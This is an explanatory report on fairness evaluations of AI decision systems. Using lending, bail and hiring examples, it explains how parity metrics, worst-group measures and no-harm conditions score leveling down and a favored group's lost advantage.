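# Leveling Down and Lost Advantage in Fairness Evaluations of AI Systems

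## What fairness evaluations measure and the ways a gap can close

A fairness evaluation of an AI system compares how the system treats different groups of people. An evaluator might measure how often a loan-screening model approves men and how often it approves women, then report the difference between the two rates, called the gap. The gap is the main measure in much research and some regulation, and developers who want a fairer system usually try to shrink it.

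The bank could close this gap in several ways, though. It could approve more women, fewer men, or some of both, or it could reject more applicants of both sexes until the rates meet at a lower level. These options affect applicants very differently. Philosophers call it leveling down when somebody loses and nobody gains. They have argued about it for decades, mostly as an objection to egalitarianism, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) applies the objection to algorithms: a smaller inequality is no improvement if the only way to get it is to lower the better-off group to the level of the worse-off one.

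### Decisions and rates

A decision system takes in facts about a person and decides something that matters to them, such as whether they get a loan, an interview or a follow-up scan. In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) write such a system as a function $d(x)$, which turns a person's visible attributes $x$ (such as age or criminal record) into a probability of taking a given action. Usually the system computes a score first. For example, a model estimates how likely an applicant is to repay, and everyone above some cutoff gets the loan.

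*Fairness in Machine Learning* (Binns, 2017) explains the usual concern about AI systems, which is that a model trained on real-world records will probably learn any patterns of discrimination they contain. Characteristics such as race, sex, religion and disability are called protected attributes. Hiding a protected attribute from the model does not solve the problem, because other features in the data give it away, as a home address can give away race. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls these features redundant encodings. Evaluators therefore mostly compare results by group, usually using three rates.

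The selection rate is the share of a group that receives the favorable decision. If a system accepts 400 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 300 of 1,000 from group B, the selection rates are 40% and 30%. Computing them requires only counting decisions, which is part of the measure's appeal to regulators. New York City's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* bars employers from using an automated hiring tool without a bias audit from the past year. Where the tool selects candidates, the audit must calculate the selection rate for each category of people and an impact ratio, which is one category's rate divided by another's.

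The other two rates depend on who deserved the favorable decision. Suppose that in each group, 500 people would repay a loan and 500 would default. If A's 400 acceptances include 350 people who would repay, its true positive rate (also called recall) is 350 out of 500, or 70%. The other 50 acceptances went to people who would default, so A's false positive rate is 50 out of 500, or 10%. If B's 300 acceptances include 250 people who would repay and 50 who would default, its true positive rate is 50% and its false positive rate is also 10%.

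Let $\hat{Y}=1$ denote the positive decision, $Y=1$ a person who truly qualifies, and $S=s$ membership of group $s$. The selection rate is $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=s)$, the true positive rate is $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, S=s)$, and the false positive rate is $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=0, S=s)$. The last two are harder to measure in practice because they depend on $Y$. A lender, for example, learns which of its borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

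### Three parity metrics

A parity metric measures whether one of these rates is equal across groups. Three such metrics are very common, and the example already contains a result for each.

| Metric | Rate that must be equal | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Selection rate | 40% | 30% | 10 points |
| Equal opportunity | True positive rate | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
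| Predictive equality | False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 0 |

Depending on the definition, the same decisions by the same system can be rated anywhere from perfectly fair to having a gap of twenty points. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) sets out several further definitions, some under more than one name (demographic parity is also called statistical parity), but these three are enough to follow most of the arguments.

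The field has several fairness metrics partly because researchers found problems with the simplest one, demographic parity. Hardt and colleagues object that it allows a lender to accept qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, as long as the percentages match. They also object that if the groups differ in how often they repay, it rules out even a perfect predictor, one that lends to everybody who will repay and to nobody else. They proposed equal opportunity instead, which requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting it in each group. A perfect predictor always passes that test. Binns notes that some fairness measures cannot all hold at once except in rare and contrived circumstances, so somebody has to choose which ones to use.

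Predictive equality comes from criminal justice, and it needs more care because the "positive" decision there is one nobody wants. Corbett-Davies and colleagues define it for judges who use a risk score to decide whether to detain a defendant before trial. A false positive is a person in jail who would not have committed a violent crime if released. They study Broward County, Florida, where courts used a commercial risk score called COMPAS. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the score marked Black defendants as risky more than twice as often as white defendants.

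Judging whether a change leaves a group worse off requires knowing which decision its members would want. A group loses when its selection rate falls in lending, or when its false positive rate rises in Broward County's assessments of defendants. A county could satisfy predictive equality by marking more harmless white defendants as dangerous until their false positive rate matched that of Black defendants, which would not help any Black defendant.

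### Paired tests, debiasing and post-training

Group rates can mislead because the people in group A may differ from those in group B in ways that matter. A paired test avoids this problem by showing the system two cases that are identical except for a group marker, such as a name, and comparing the decisions. Economists have long tested human employers in a similar way by sending them made-up applications, a design called a correspondence experiment.

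Audits of language models often use a looser version of this idea. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, made eight versions of every résumé, one for each combination of two genders, two races and two disability statuses. But the models chose between candidates with different qualifications and never saw two versions of the same résumé side by side. The study's comparisons between "otherwise identical" candidates come from a regression that holds qualifications constant. This is a sensible way to cover many occupations, but it depends on the regression having the right form.

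A paired test can show that the marker changed the answer, but not which of the two answers was right. Suppose a model gives a résumé 7 out of 10 under one name and 8 out of 10 under another. It would pass the test if both scores were 7, both were 8, or both were 3.

Debiasing is any change to data, training, prompts, internal activations or outputs that is meant to reduce differences in treatment between groups. Post-training is the later training that turns a text-predicting language model into an assistant that follows instructions and norms.

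In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) distinguish measures, simple computations that describe how unfair a system appears to be, from methods, which alter the system to improve the measure. They accept gap measures as a warning sign but worry when developers use the gap to decide which model to deploy.

### Four ways to close the same gap

In the earlier example, group A has a selection rate of 40% and group B has a rate of 30%. Each of the following four changes brings the gap to zero.

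| | Group A | Group B | People accepted in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 40% | 30% | 700 |
| Leveling up | 40% | 40% | 800 |
| Transfer | 35% | 35% | 700 |
| Leveling down | 30% | 30% | 600 |
| Leveling down that hurts both | 25% | 25% | 500 |

Under leveling up, 100 more people from B get the loan and A's rate stays the same. Under the transfer, A loses 50 acceptances and B gains 50. At 30/30, A loses 100 acceptances and B gains none. At 25/25, A loses 150 and B loses 50, which leaves B, the group the change was presumably meant to help, worse off than before.

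An evaluation that reports only the gap in selection rates gives all four the same perfect result. Mittelstadt and colleagues call demographic parity underspecified because a classifier can satisfy it by accepting everyone, no one, or any share in between, provided that the share is the same for each group. Hardt and colleagues note that a predictor that always gives the same answer also trivially satisfies their stricter criterion, equalized odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. Something other than the fairness requirement has to determine how many people are accepted, usually accuracy, money, or the number of places. Other kinds of measure behave differently. In the lending-style model of *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), putting more weight on a measure based on the worst-off group lowers no group's acceptance rate,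 while putting more weight on equality can mean accepting fewer people from the advantaged group.

The last column of the table matters as much as the first two. If an employer has 700 interview slots and intends to fill them all, 35/35 is the only one of the four outcomes available. Leveling up requires 100 more slots, which somebody has to pay for. Lenders and cancer-screening programs can often select more people, but a health authority may have the money to scan only a fixed share of the population. Some audits build this limit into the test. In the hiring task that Wang and colleagues set, the model picks one of two candidates every time, so selecting one always means rejecting the other. Such a test can record only transfers and cannot detect leveling down, whatever the model would do if it could select any number of applicants.

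Leveling down also happens in practice. As part of a legal settlement, Meta changed its ad delivery so that certain ads, including those for opportunities such as jobs, would reach a more balanced audience. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the change improved the metrics used to judge compliance with the settlement, but also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw the opportunity ads. The compliance metrics did not require total impressions to hold steady. In the table, this result would appear as an improvement in the gap column and a drop in the last column.

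The rates in such a table describe groups, and a group's rate can hold steady while the individuals accepted change. At 40/40, the 400 people accepted from A might not be the same 400 as before, so "no group worse off" does not mean "no person worse off". Treating a higher acceptance rate as a gain also assumes that acceptance is good for whoever gets it. The table shows 40/40 whether the 100 extra people accepted from B would all repay or all default. If they would all repay, B's true positive rate rises from 50% to 70% and matches A's. If they would all default, B's true positive rate stays at 50%, its false positive rate triples to 30%, and 100 people have a loan that will probably damage their credit.

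Real changes seldom bring a gap exactly to zero, but the same terms apply when a gap only narrows. Yang, Chang and Chen (2026), in *Fairness May Backfire*, list the possible patterns. Both groups' rates can fall, with a larger drop for the group that was ahead; both can rise, with a larger gain for the group that was behind; or the two rates can move toward each other.

### What counts as leveling down

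In the strict sense, leveling down means closing a gap by making at least one group worse off and no group better off. By that definition, 30/30 and 25/25 are leveling down and 35/35 is not. Here the term has this strict meaning unless otherwise noted. Several authors use it more broadly, and nearly all of the disagreement is about cases like 35/35.

Yang and colleagues introduce leveling down as fairness achieved by making "one or both groups worse off". Group A is worse off at 35/35, so the transfer qualifies. (When they get to their theorems they mostly keep the term for cases in which both groups' rates go down, which is closer to the strict sense.)

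Mittelstadt and colleagues instead ask whether the better-off group's loss was needed to help the other group. They illustrate this with an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer. The system has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients, so it misses a larger share of their future cancers. The developers first switch some Black patients from "low risk" to "high risk", choosing those whom the system rated "low risk" with the least confidence. This catches more cancers but leads to some unnecessary scans. Eventually, further switching would reduce accuracy too much, and a gap in recall still remains. The developers can then take the optional step of switching some white patients from "high risk" to "low risk", which closes the gap but leaves more white patients undiagnosed.

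In a hypothetical example, recall starts at 80% for white patients and 60% for Black patients. The first step raises recall for Black patients to 70%, and the further step lowers recall for white patients to 70%. The further step doesn't help Black patients, whose recall had already reached 70%. Someone who saw only the start and the finish would call the change a transfer, because one group gained ten points and the other lost ten.

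This broader definition seems to capture better what people find objectionable, but it is much harder to apply. Checking the strict definition takes four numbers, two from before the change and two from after. To apply the broader one to the lending example, an evaluator has to know whether the lender could have reached 40/35, giving B the same gain with no loss to A. With 700 fixed places it could not have, because B could gain only if A lost. With no fixed limit it perhaps could have. Published evaluations seldom contain the information needed to tell. The choice of definition also greatly affects any claim about how common leveling down is, because a method that routinely takes from one group and gives to the other always counts as leveling down under the loosest definition and never under the strict one.

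In this report, "lost advantage" means a fall in a favored group's own rate after a change to the system. This is a working label, not an established term. It is purely descriptive and does not imply that group A had any right to its 40% rate. In the four changes above, A's lost advantage is 0, 5, 10 and 15 points. It is 0 at 40/40 because A's own rate has not moved, although A no longer leads B. The five points lost at 35/35 might have been good loans to reliable borrowers, or they might have come from an unjustified bonus that the model gave to A's members. Which it was depends on the baseline used for comparison, and that baseline cannot be determined from the rates alone.

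### Favored is not the same as historically advantaged

The word "advantaged" is ambiguous. Yang and colleagues use it for whichever group has the higher rate under the metric in question, reasoning that the model favors that group relative to the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues likewise call a group disadvantaged when its selection rate or recall is below average. Both uses describe a model's output, whereas in ordinary speech an advantaged group is one that society has treated better over a long time. "Favored" is a clearer word for the group that gets the good result more often from a particular system, because it doesn't refer to the group's history.

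The group a system favors is often the historically advantaged one, as in Broward County, Florida, where the risk score favored white defendants. But a system can also favor a historically disadvantaged group. Wang and colleagues found that language models trained to follow instructions picked Black candidates about 8% more often than otherwise identical white ones, whereas in past experiments human employers gave Black applicants about a third fewer positive responses. Removing the Black candidates' advantage is a different act from removing white defendants' advantage in Broward County, even if the arithmetic is the same.

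Hardt and colleagues call the parity metrics oblivious because they depend only on the joint statistics of the decisions, the true outcomes and the group labels. Swapping the names of groups A and B therefore does not change the size of the gap. Binns asks whether unequal treatment of a group is worse when the group already faces wider inequality than when it generally does well. People disagree, but anyone who thinks it is worse has to look outside the metric for the group's history.

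Which group a system favors can depend on the rate being compared. A lender might accept 400 of 1,000 people from A and 300 of 1,000 from B, and everyone it accepts would repay. If 800 people in A and 400 in B would repay, A has the higher selection rate (40% to 30%), but B has the higher true positive rate (75% to 50%). A developer trying to close the gap could therefore take an advantage from either group, depending on which metric the evaluation used.

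## How fairness metrics score the removal of an advantage

A gap metric gives all four changes to the lending example the same perfect score. Other measures score them differently because they depend on how high the selection rates are or compare each group's rate with its rate under the original system. The table below gives the scores, with a higher selection rate counting as better for the group.

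| Measure | Original (40/30) | Leveling up (40/40) | Transfer (35/35) | Leveling down (30/30) | Leveling down that hurts both (25/25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute gap | 10 points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Signed gap (A minus B) | +10 points | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ratio of lower rate to higher | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Four-fifths rule | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Worst-group rate | 30% | 40% | 35% | 30% | 25% |
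| Average rate | 35% | 40% | 35% | 30% | 25% |
| Welfare sum, extra weight on the lower rate | 33.3 | 40 | 35 | 30 | 25 |
| No-harm condition | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |

### Gaps and ratios

Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the selection rates of groups A and B. The absolute gap, $|p_A - p_B|$, shrinks whenever the rates move closer together, whichever one changes. The signed gap, $p_A - p_B$, also shows which group is ahead, which helps when a correction goes too far. If a developer cuts A's rate from 40% to 25% and leaves B's at 30%, the absolute gap falls from 10 points to 5, which looks like progress. The signed gap goes from +10 to −5, which shows that A is now behind. But when the rates are equal, the signed gap is zero for all four outcomes.

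The gap between groups can also widen when every group gains. *Yielding Fairness* (2026) compares groups by their level of complaints about a ranking, and notes that a penalty on the absolute gap rewards extra complaints in the group that had fewer. In its worked example, the two groups start with complaint levels of 1/2 and 1/4. One method lowers these to 1/3 and 0, which widens the gap from 1/4 to 1/3 even though both groups complain less. Another halves both levels, which also halves the gap.

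The ratio is $\min(p_A, p_B)/\max(p_A, p_B)$, which is higher when the proportional difference is smaller. It is the basis of the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment law. Narla (2026) explains in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* that a selection rate below 80% of the most-favored group's rate counts as evidence of adverse impact. The original system fails with a ratio of 0.75. The lender could pass by accepting 20 more people from B, which gives 32/40. It could also pass by rejecting 25 more people from A, which gives 30/37.5 but doesn't help anyone in B.

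The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Some agencies are now abandoning the guidelines. The Office of Personnel Management removed references to them from its regulations on July 31, 2026, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The Justice Department had concluded in a June opinion that their framework was inconsistent with Title VII, the main US statute on employment discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also plans to rescind parts of the guidelines. The National Law Review reported that final action was projected for November 2026, with an effective date in January 2027. Researchers will probably keep using the 0.8 threshold whatever happens to the guidelines, since Narla describes it as a general research convention well beyond employment.

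Gaps and ratios give different results when both rates change in proportion. Suppose the lender halves everyone's chances, from 40% and 30% to 20% and 15%. The gap falls from 10 points to 5, well within the 10-point limit that many researchers treat as acceptable, while the ratio stays at 0.75. So cutting all rates in proportion at least doesn't improve a ratio-based score.

A ratio measure of fairness can give a higher score to a model that is worse for every group. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two models. The first has true positive rates of 0.50 for the worst group and 0.60 for the best, while the second has 0.65 and 0.95. The second model is better for both groups, but its ratio is only 0.68 (0.65/0.95), compared with 0.83 (0.50/0.60) for the first. With a threshold of 0.8, only the first model would pass.

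Ratios also depend on whether the evaluator counts good or bad outcomes. If two groups have false positive rates of 10% and 20%, the ratio is 0.5. Raising the rates to 50% and 60% brings the ratio to 0.83, even though false positives are now much more common in both groups. Maheshwari and colleagues found this flaw in an earlier extension of the ratio measure to false positive rates and fixed it by converting every rate so that higher means better.

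### Worst-group rates, averages and welfare sums

The next three measures in the table come from one formula:

$$W = w \cdot \min(p_A, p_B) + (1-w) \cdot \max(p_A, p_B)$$

Here $w$ is the weight on whichever group has the lower rate. Setting $w = 1$ gives the worst-group rate, which rewards only gains for the group that is behind. Setting $w = 1/2$ gives the average rate when the groups are the same size, and rewards accepting more people from either group. Values in between give a welfare sum that rewards gains for both groups but gives more weight to the worse-off group. The table uses $w = 2/3$.

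All three metrics rank the four outcomes in the same order, with 40/40 first and 25/25 last. Detecting a lost advantage depends on how those outcomes compare with the original system, and here the metrics differ. The worst-group rate is 30% both for the original system and for leveling down to 30/30, so 100 people in A lose their loans with no effect on the score. The average is 35% both before and after the transfer, because it doesn't depend on how acceptances are split between the groups. The welfare sum gives the original system and the four outcomes five different scores, with the transfer above the original and the original above 30/30.

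The transfer scores higher than the original for any $w$ above 1/2, and the gap widens as $w$ rises. Choosing $w$ is a moral judgment about how much a loan to a member of B should count relative to a loan to a member of A.

In philosophy, prioritarianism is the view that benefits matter more when they go to people who are worse off. Its usual formula bases the extra weight on how badly off people are in absolute terms rather than on their rank. For example, a metric could add the square roots of the two rates, since a square root rises fastest at low values. This gives the same order here: 40/40, 35/35, the original, 30/30, 25/25. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) names prioritarianism as a candidate for future fairness criteria but does not develop a prioritarian criterion.

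Worst-group measures are much more common. They come from John Rawls's difference principle, which calls for making the least advantaged group as well off as possible, an approach generally known as maximin. They give a developer no reason to hurt A for its own sake. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* shows why with a lending-style model in which each group has its own cutoff and a group's losses depend only on that cutoff. Raising A's cutoff cannot help B in this model, so it never improves a worst-group score. With 700 fixed places, the two cutoffs are linked, and the transfer would improve that score.

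A worst-group rate also permits very large gaps. A change from 40/30 to 60/31 counts as an improvement, because B gained a point, although A is now 29 points ahead. Anybody who cares about the gap itself will want to report it alongside. (A minimum rate constraint, which requires every group to reach a set floor, likewise leaves differences above the floor alone.)

Hertweck and colleagues raise another problem with applying maximin to groups. Rawls's followers mostly discuss the worst-off individuals, who may belong to a group that does well on average. A measure based on the group with the lowest average then gives them no weight. In the lending example, rejected applicants from A are no better off than rejected applicants from B, but only B's rate affects the score.

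The group with the lowest accuracy can also change. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, points out that two audits can report the same worst-group accuracy for different groups. Tomar examined cases where developers adjusted a model with group-specific cutoffs, which narrowed a race or sex gap but worsened some result for combined race-and-sex groups. In 73.4% of these cases, a different group had the lowest accuracy after the adjustment. But rerunning the original training with a different random seed changed the worst group in 58.4% of comparable cases, so most of these changes are noise among groups with similar accuracy. The adjustment probably has a real effect of about 15 percentage points beyond that noise.

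Averages become less useful for detecting one group's loss as the number of groups grows. If an evaluator combines race, sex and age into twenty groups of equal size, a 10-point fall for one group lowers the average by only half a point. Maheshwari and colleagues give this as a reason leveling down often goes unnoticed when researchers study combined groups.

Their remedy is a score that combines the worst group's performance with the relative performance of the best and worst groups. The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0, where only the relative difference counts, to 1, where only the worst group's performance does. This improves on a pure ratio, but $\alpha$ has to be surprisingly high, above about 0.81, before the model with rates of 0.65 and 0.95 overtakes the one with 0.50 and 0.60 in their own example. They recommend 0.75 for situations that call for more attention to the worst group, and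 at that setting the score still ranks the second model higher, although it is worse for everyone.

### The no-harm condition

A more direct way to rule out leveling down is to forbid losses. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, state such a no-harm condition for image classifiers. Let $h_0$ be the original model, $h$ the changed one, and $R$ a risk function that measures how bad a decision is. The condition is

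$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(h(X),Y) \mid S=s\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(h_0(X),Y) \mid S=s\big] \quad \text{for every group } s.$$

No group's average risk may be higher under the new model than under the original. We can apply this to selection rates by counting each rejection as a risk of 1 and each acceptance as 0, so that a group's risk is its rejection rate. The original risks are 60% for A and 70% for B. Leveling up passes because it keeps A's risk at 60% and lowers B's to 60%. The other three changes fail because A's risk rises to 65% under the transfer, 70% under leveling down, and 75% when both groups are selected at a rate of 25%.

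The original system passes too, since it is no worse than itself. The condition rewards avoiding losses, and it needs a companion measure that rewards closing the gap. Tan and colleagues handle this by sorting candidate models into four zones, using each group's accuracy:

- Optimal: both groups do better than under the original.
- Sub-optimal: the disadvantaged group gains and the advantaged group loses.
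- Degradation: both groups lose.
- Unwanted: the advantaged group gains and the disadvantaged group loses.

The selection method checks the optimal zone first, then the sub-optimal zone, then the degradation zone. In the first two zones, it picks the model with the smallest gap. In the degradation zone, it picks the model closest to the original, because a model that guesses at random could equalize accuracy perfectly. If the zones are based on selection rates instead of accuracy, the transfer is sub-optimal and 25/25 is degradation. Leveling down to 30/30 falls on the border between sub-optimal and degradation, since B neither gains nor loses.

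The result depends heavily on which model is used as the baseline. A developer who starts from a poorly trained model can easily improve on it for every group. To avoid this, Tan and colleagues first train many models for accuracy alone. They then choose as their baseline the model whose accuracy for each group comes closest to the best that any of these models reached for that group.

Small groups also make changes in accuracy harder to interpret. Tomar compared pairs of models trained without debiasing that differed only in their random seed, which also changed the sample of data. The hardest-hit of roughly a dozen groups typically lost 5.6 points more accuracy than the population as a whole. An evaluator who allowed no tolerance for this variation would often find "harm" in a routine retraining.

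### Advantages that the no-harm condition protects

The condition sets the minimum for each group at how the original system treated it, whether or not that treatment was fair. Suppose A and B are equally creditworthy, but the original model adds a few points to the score of everyone in A because the loan officers in its training data favored them. The bonus lifts 100 people from A over the cutoff. Removing it lowers A's approval rate from 40% to 30% and leaves B's at 30%.

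The model now treats the two groups alike, but it still fails the no-harm condition, just as it would if the developer had picked 100 reliable borrowers from A and rejected them. The lender can pass only by keeping the bonus or by giving B an equivalent one. It cannot give B one because the number of places is fixed at 700, and any gain for B would reduce A's 400 acceptances. The condition therefore rules out every correction.

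The no-harm condition gives no credit for removing an advantage, even when the advantage was a mistake. This seems to be a serious defect in a fairness test. Gap metrics have the opposite defect, because they give a perfect score for removing an advantage however the developer does it. Removing an advantage from a historically disadvantaged group also fails the no-harm condition.

A correction that fails the condition when risk is measured by rejections can pass when risk is measured by errors. In the lending example, A's 400 acceptances include 50 people who would default, and the lender turns away 150 who would repay, for a total of 200 errors, or 20%. If the developer's correction removes exactly the 50 future defaulters, A's selection rate falls to 35%, but its error rate also falls, to 15%.

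The same distinction matters for leveling up. B starts with 300 errors, an error rate of 30%. If the 100 extra people accepted from B would all repay, B's error rate drops to 20% and the change passes on either definition. If they would all default, B's error rate rises to 40%, and the change passes on selection rates but fails on error rates.

Error counts are only as reliable as the record of who was truly qualified. A lender can check whether its borrowers repaid, but an employer might train and test a hiring model on managers' past ratings. If those managers overrated group A, the inflated ratings count as correct answers in the test data. Removing A's bonus then raises A's measured error rate, so the no-harm condition protects the bonus even when harm is defined by errors.

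### Signed gaps and flip rates in paired tests

Suppose a paired test has $n$ pairs of cases that differ only in the group marker. Let $n_A$ be the number in which the system accepts only the version marked A, and $n_B$ the number in which it accepts only the version marked B. Then

$$\text{signed gap} = \frac{n_A - n_B}{n}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = \frac{n_A + n_B}{n}.$$

The signed gap is zero when equal numbers of decisions flip in each direction. The flip rate is how often the decision changes when only the marker changes, so it is zero only when no decisions flip. It is never smaller than the absolute gap, but it can be much larger. The table shows four possible results for 100 pairs.

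| System | Accepts both | Accepts only A's version | Accepts only B's version | Rejects both | Signed gap | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 10 | 0 | 60 | +10 points | 10% |
| Flips that cancel | 25 | 10 | 10 | 55 | 0 | 20% |
| Advantage extended to B | 40 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| Advantage removed | 30 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 0 | 0% |

In the second row, the system accepts 35 cases under each marker, so the gap is zero. But the outcome now depends on the marker in 20 cases out of 100, twice as many as before. This could happen if a hiring model favored men for warehouse jobs and women for nursing jobs. A man turned down for a nursing job gets no benefit from the model favoring men for warehouse jobs.

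The last two rows have the same signed gap and flip rate, but in one row the system accepts ten more cases under each marker than in the other.

A language model can have a high flip rate but only a small gap between groups. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) asked five models to rate the urgency of emergency patients from their case descriptions, on a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The study used a female and a male version of 9,346 cases. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super rated the two versions differently in 43.8% of pairs, but the shares of women and men it placed in the two most urgent levels differed by only 0.7 percentage points.

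Part of the explanation is that the flips nearly cancelled out. For every 100 flips that gave the male version the less urgent rating, 92 gave it to the female version. The gap also changes only when a rating crosses the line between levels 2 and 3, so a flip from 3 to 4 doesn't affect it.

The results for DeepSeek-V3.1 show why an evaluator needs to measure the direction of flips as well as their rate. Under the ordinary prompt, its ratings flipped in 12.0% of pairs, and the female version got the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the male version. Young and Matthews then removed the patient's name, age and gender from the prompt. The ratio fell to 1.00, so the directional measure no longer showed a bias, but the flip rate barely changed, at 11.9%.

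The directional measure is probably the better guide. The two versions of each case differed only in name and gender, so removing both should have made them identical. Flips between identical texts are random and would tend to cancel, as these did. Young and Matthews measured this random variation directly only for Google's Gemini-3-Flash, where 2 of 499 repeated cases came out differently. It may be far greater for other models. Nemotron's flip rate rose to 63.5% when the prompt contained no name, age or gender, which suggests that much of its original 43.8% had little to do with gender.

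### Inputs that reveal a lost advantage

Mittelstadt and colleagues observe that fairness reports usually reduce the rates of two groups to a single difference, so readers cannot tell whether either group's rate fell. Gaps and ratios omit each group's own rate before and after the change. Readers can calculate every selection-rate score in the first table from those four rates, but they cannot recover the rates from the scores alone.

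A report of a worst-group rate also has to name that group and give the other groups' rates, since a group can lose its entire advantage without changing the lowest rate. Judging whether the score is good also requires knowing what other results were possible. Hertweck and colleagues note that an evaluator can check equality from the actual results alone, whereas maximin always involves comparing them with feasible alternatives. With 700 places, the highest the lender can raise the lowest rate is 35%, but with 800 it could raise it to 40%.

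Averages and welfare sums need to be reported with the group rates, because different losses can produce the same score. With two-thirds of the weight on the lower rate, the welfare sum falls from 33.3 to 30 whether A drops by ten points, to 30/30, or B drops by five, to 40/25.

The no-harm condition compares each group's results under both models, so it identifies the group that lost. It lacks evidence independent of the loan officers' opinions, such as repayment records, to show whether the original treatment was correct.

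For a paired test, the evaluator needs the four counts from the second table, before and after the change. The number of cases accepted under A's marker shows whether A's advantage disappeared because A was accepted less often or because B was accepted more often. Repeated runs of identical cases show how many of the flips would have happened anyway.

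## Why enforcing parity lowers the favored group's results

A lender that enforces parity has to make two groups' rates match, but they can match at any level. Most fairness methods equalize the rates in whichever way adds the fewest errors, and that determines the level. This usually means taking some favorable decisions away from the favored group, even if nobody intended that.

### The least certain cases

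Suppose a model gives each applicant a score $p$, the probability that the applicant would repay. The scores are calibrated, so 55% of the people who score 0.55 would repay. If accepting someone who defaults and rejecting someone who would have repaid each count as one mistake, the lender makes the fewest mistakes by accepting everyone who scores above 0.5.

Accepting someone with score $p$ is a mistake with probability $1-p$, and rejecting them is a mistake with probability $p$. Switching a rejection to an acceptance therefore adds $(1-p)-p = 1-2p$ expected errors, while switching an acceptance to a rejection adds $2p-1$. Accepting an applicant at 0.45 or rejecting one at 0.55 adds 0.10 expected errors, but accepting one at 0.35 adds 0.30. Changing a decision near the cutoff adds few expected errors because accepting and rejecting are almost equally likely to be mistakes there.

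Suppose the lender accepts 500 of the 1,000 people in group A and 300 of the 1,000 in group B, a difference of 200. In each group, the 100 people just above the cutoff score 0.55 and the next 100 above them score 0.65. The 100 people just below the cutoff score 0.45 and the next 100 below them score 0.35.

| Change | Accepted from A | Accepted from B | Extra expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 100 from B at 0.45, reject 100 from A at 0.55 | 400 | 400 | 20 |
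| Accept 200 from B (100 at 0.45, 100 at 0.35) | 500 | 500 | 40 |
| Reject 200 from A (100 at 0.55, 100 at 0.65) | 300 | 300 | 40 |
| Accept only 100 from B at 0.45 | 500 | 400 | 10 |

The transfer closes the gap completely with the smallest loss of accuracy. In either group, the second hundred changes reduce accuracy three times as much as the first hundred, so splitting the changes between the groups loses less accuracy than making them all in one. Leveling down and leveling up reduce accuracy by the same amount here, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer leveling down.

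A lender that finds defaults especially expensive would use a higher cutoff, perhaps 0.8. The decisions it could change with the least loss would then be those near 0.8, and the rest of the argument would be the same.

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that many methods behave this way without explicitly setting cutoffs. They cite Michael Lohaus and colleagues, who found that a range of methods for enforcing demographic parity made statistically indistinguishable decisions about individuals.

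The argument does assume that the developer measures errors on people the model hasn't already seen. In *OxonFair*, which describes a toolkit for enforcing fairness, Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) used another popular toolkit, Fairlearn, to equalize true positive rates between groups for a decision tree trained on US census data. The tree had memorized its training data, so it scored 100% there with no gap between groups, and Fairlearn had nothing to correct. On new data, the gap in true positive rates was 8.8 points. Enforcing fairness on held-out data cut it to 1.1 points with the same 81% accuracy. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that when developers choose models using memorized data, even the disfavored group is not guaranteed to gain.

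### A separate cutoff for each group

Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved in 2017 that the best way to satisfy demographic parity or predictive equality is to give each group its own risk cutoff. In their bail setting, $p$ is the probability that a defendant would commit a violent crime if released, and $c$ is the harm of detaining somebody, measured in violent crimes prevented. Detaining a defendant therefore has an expected net benefit of $p-c$. Without a fairness requirement, a judge should detain everybody with $p$ of at least $c$, whatever their race.

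The proof is simple for demographic parity. Whatever share of each group the court detains, it does best to detain the riskiest people in that group, which means using a risk cutoff for each group. As the share rises, the people added are less and less risky, so there is a single best share. The proof for predictive equality is harder, but it also leads to a separate cutoff for each group.

In their Broward County data, a single cutoff that detained 30% of defendants would detain 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants, the favored group. If the total stays at 30%, demographic parity means detaining 30% of each group, which raises the detention rate for white defendants by 12 points. About 17% of the people detained under parity would have been released under the single cutoff. The court would also release an equal number of riskier defendants, and the researchers estimated that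 violent crime by released defendants would rise by 9%.

Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, extend the result to a much wider class of fairness measures, including Rawlsian and prioritarian ones, and to requirements that narrow a gap without closing it. The best trade-offs still come from setting a score cutoff for each group, whether the developer changes the data, the training or the outputs. But for some measures, the best rule sets an upper limit on the score and selects people who are less likely to succeed. The explanation based on the least certain cases doesn't cover those rules, but it fits the common parity metrics well.

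### When the system may use the group attribute

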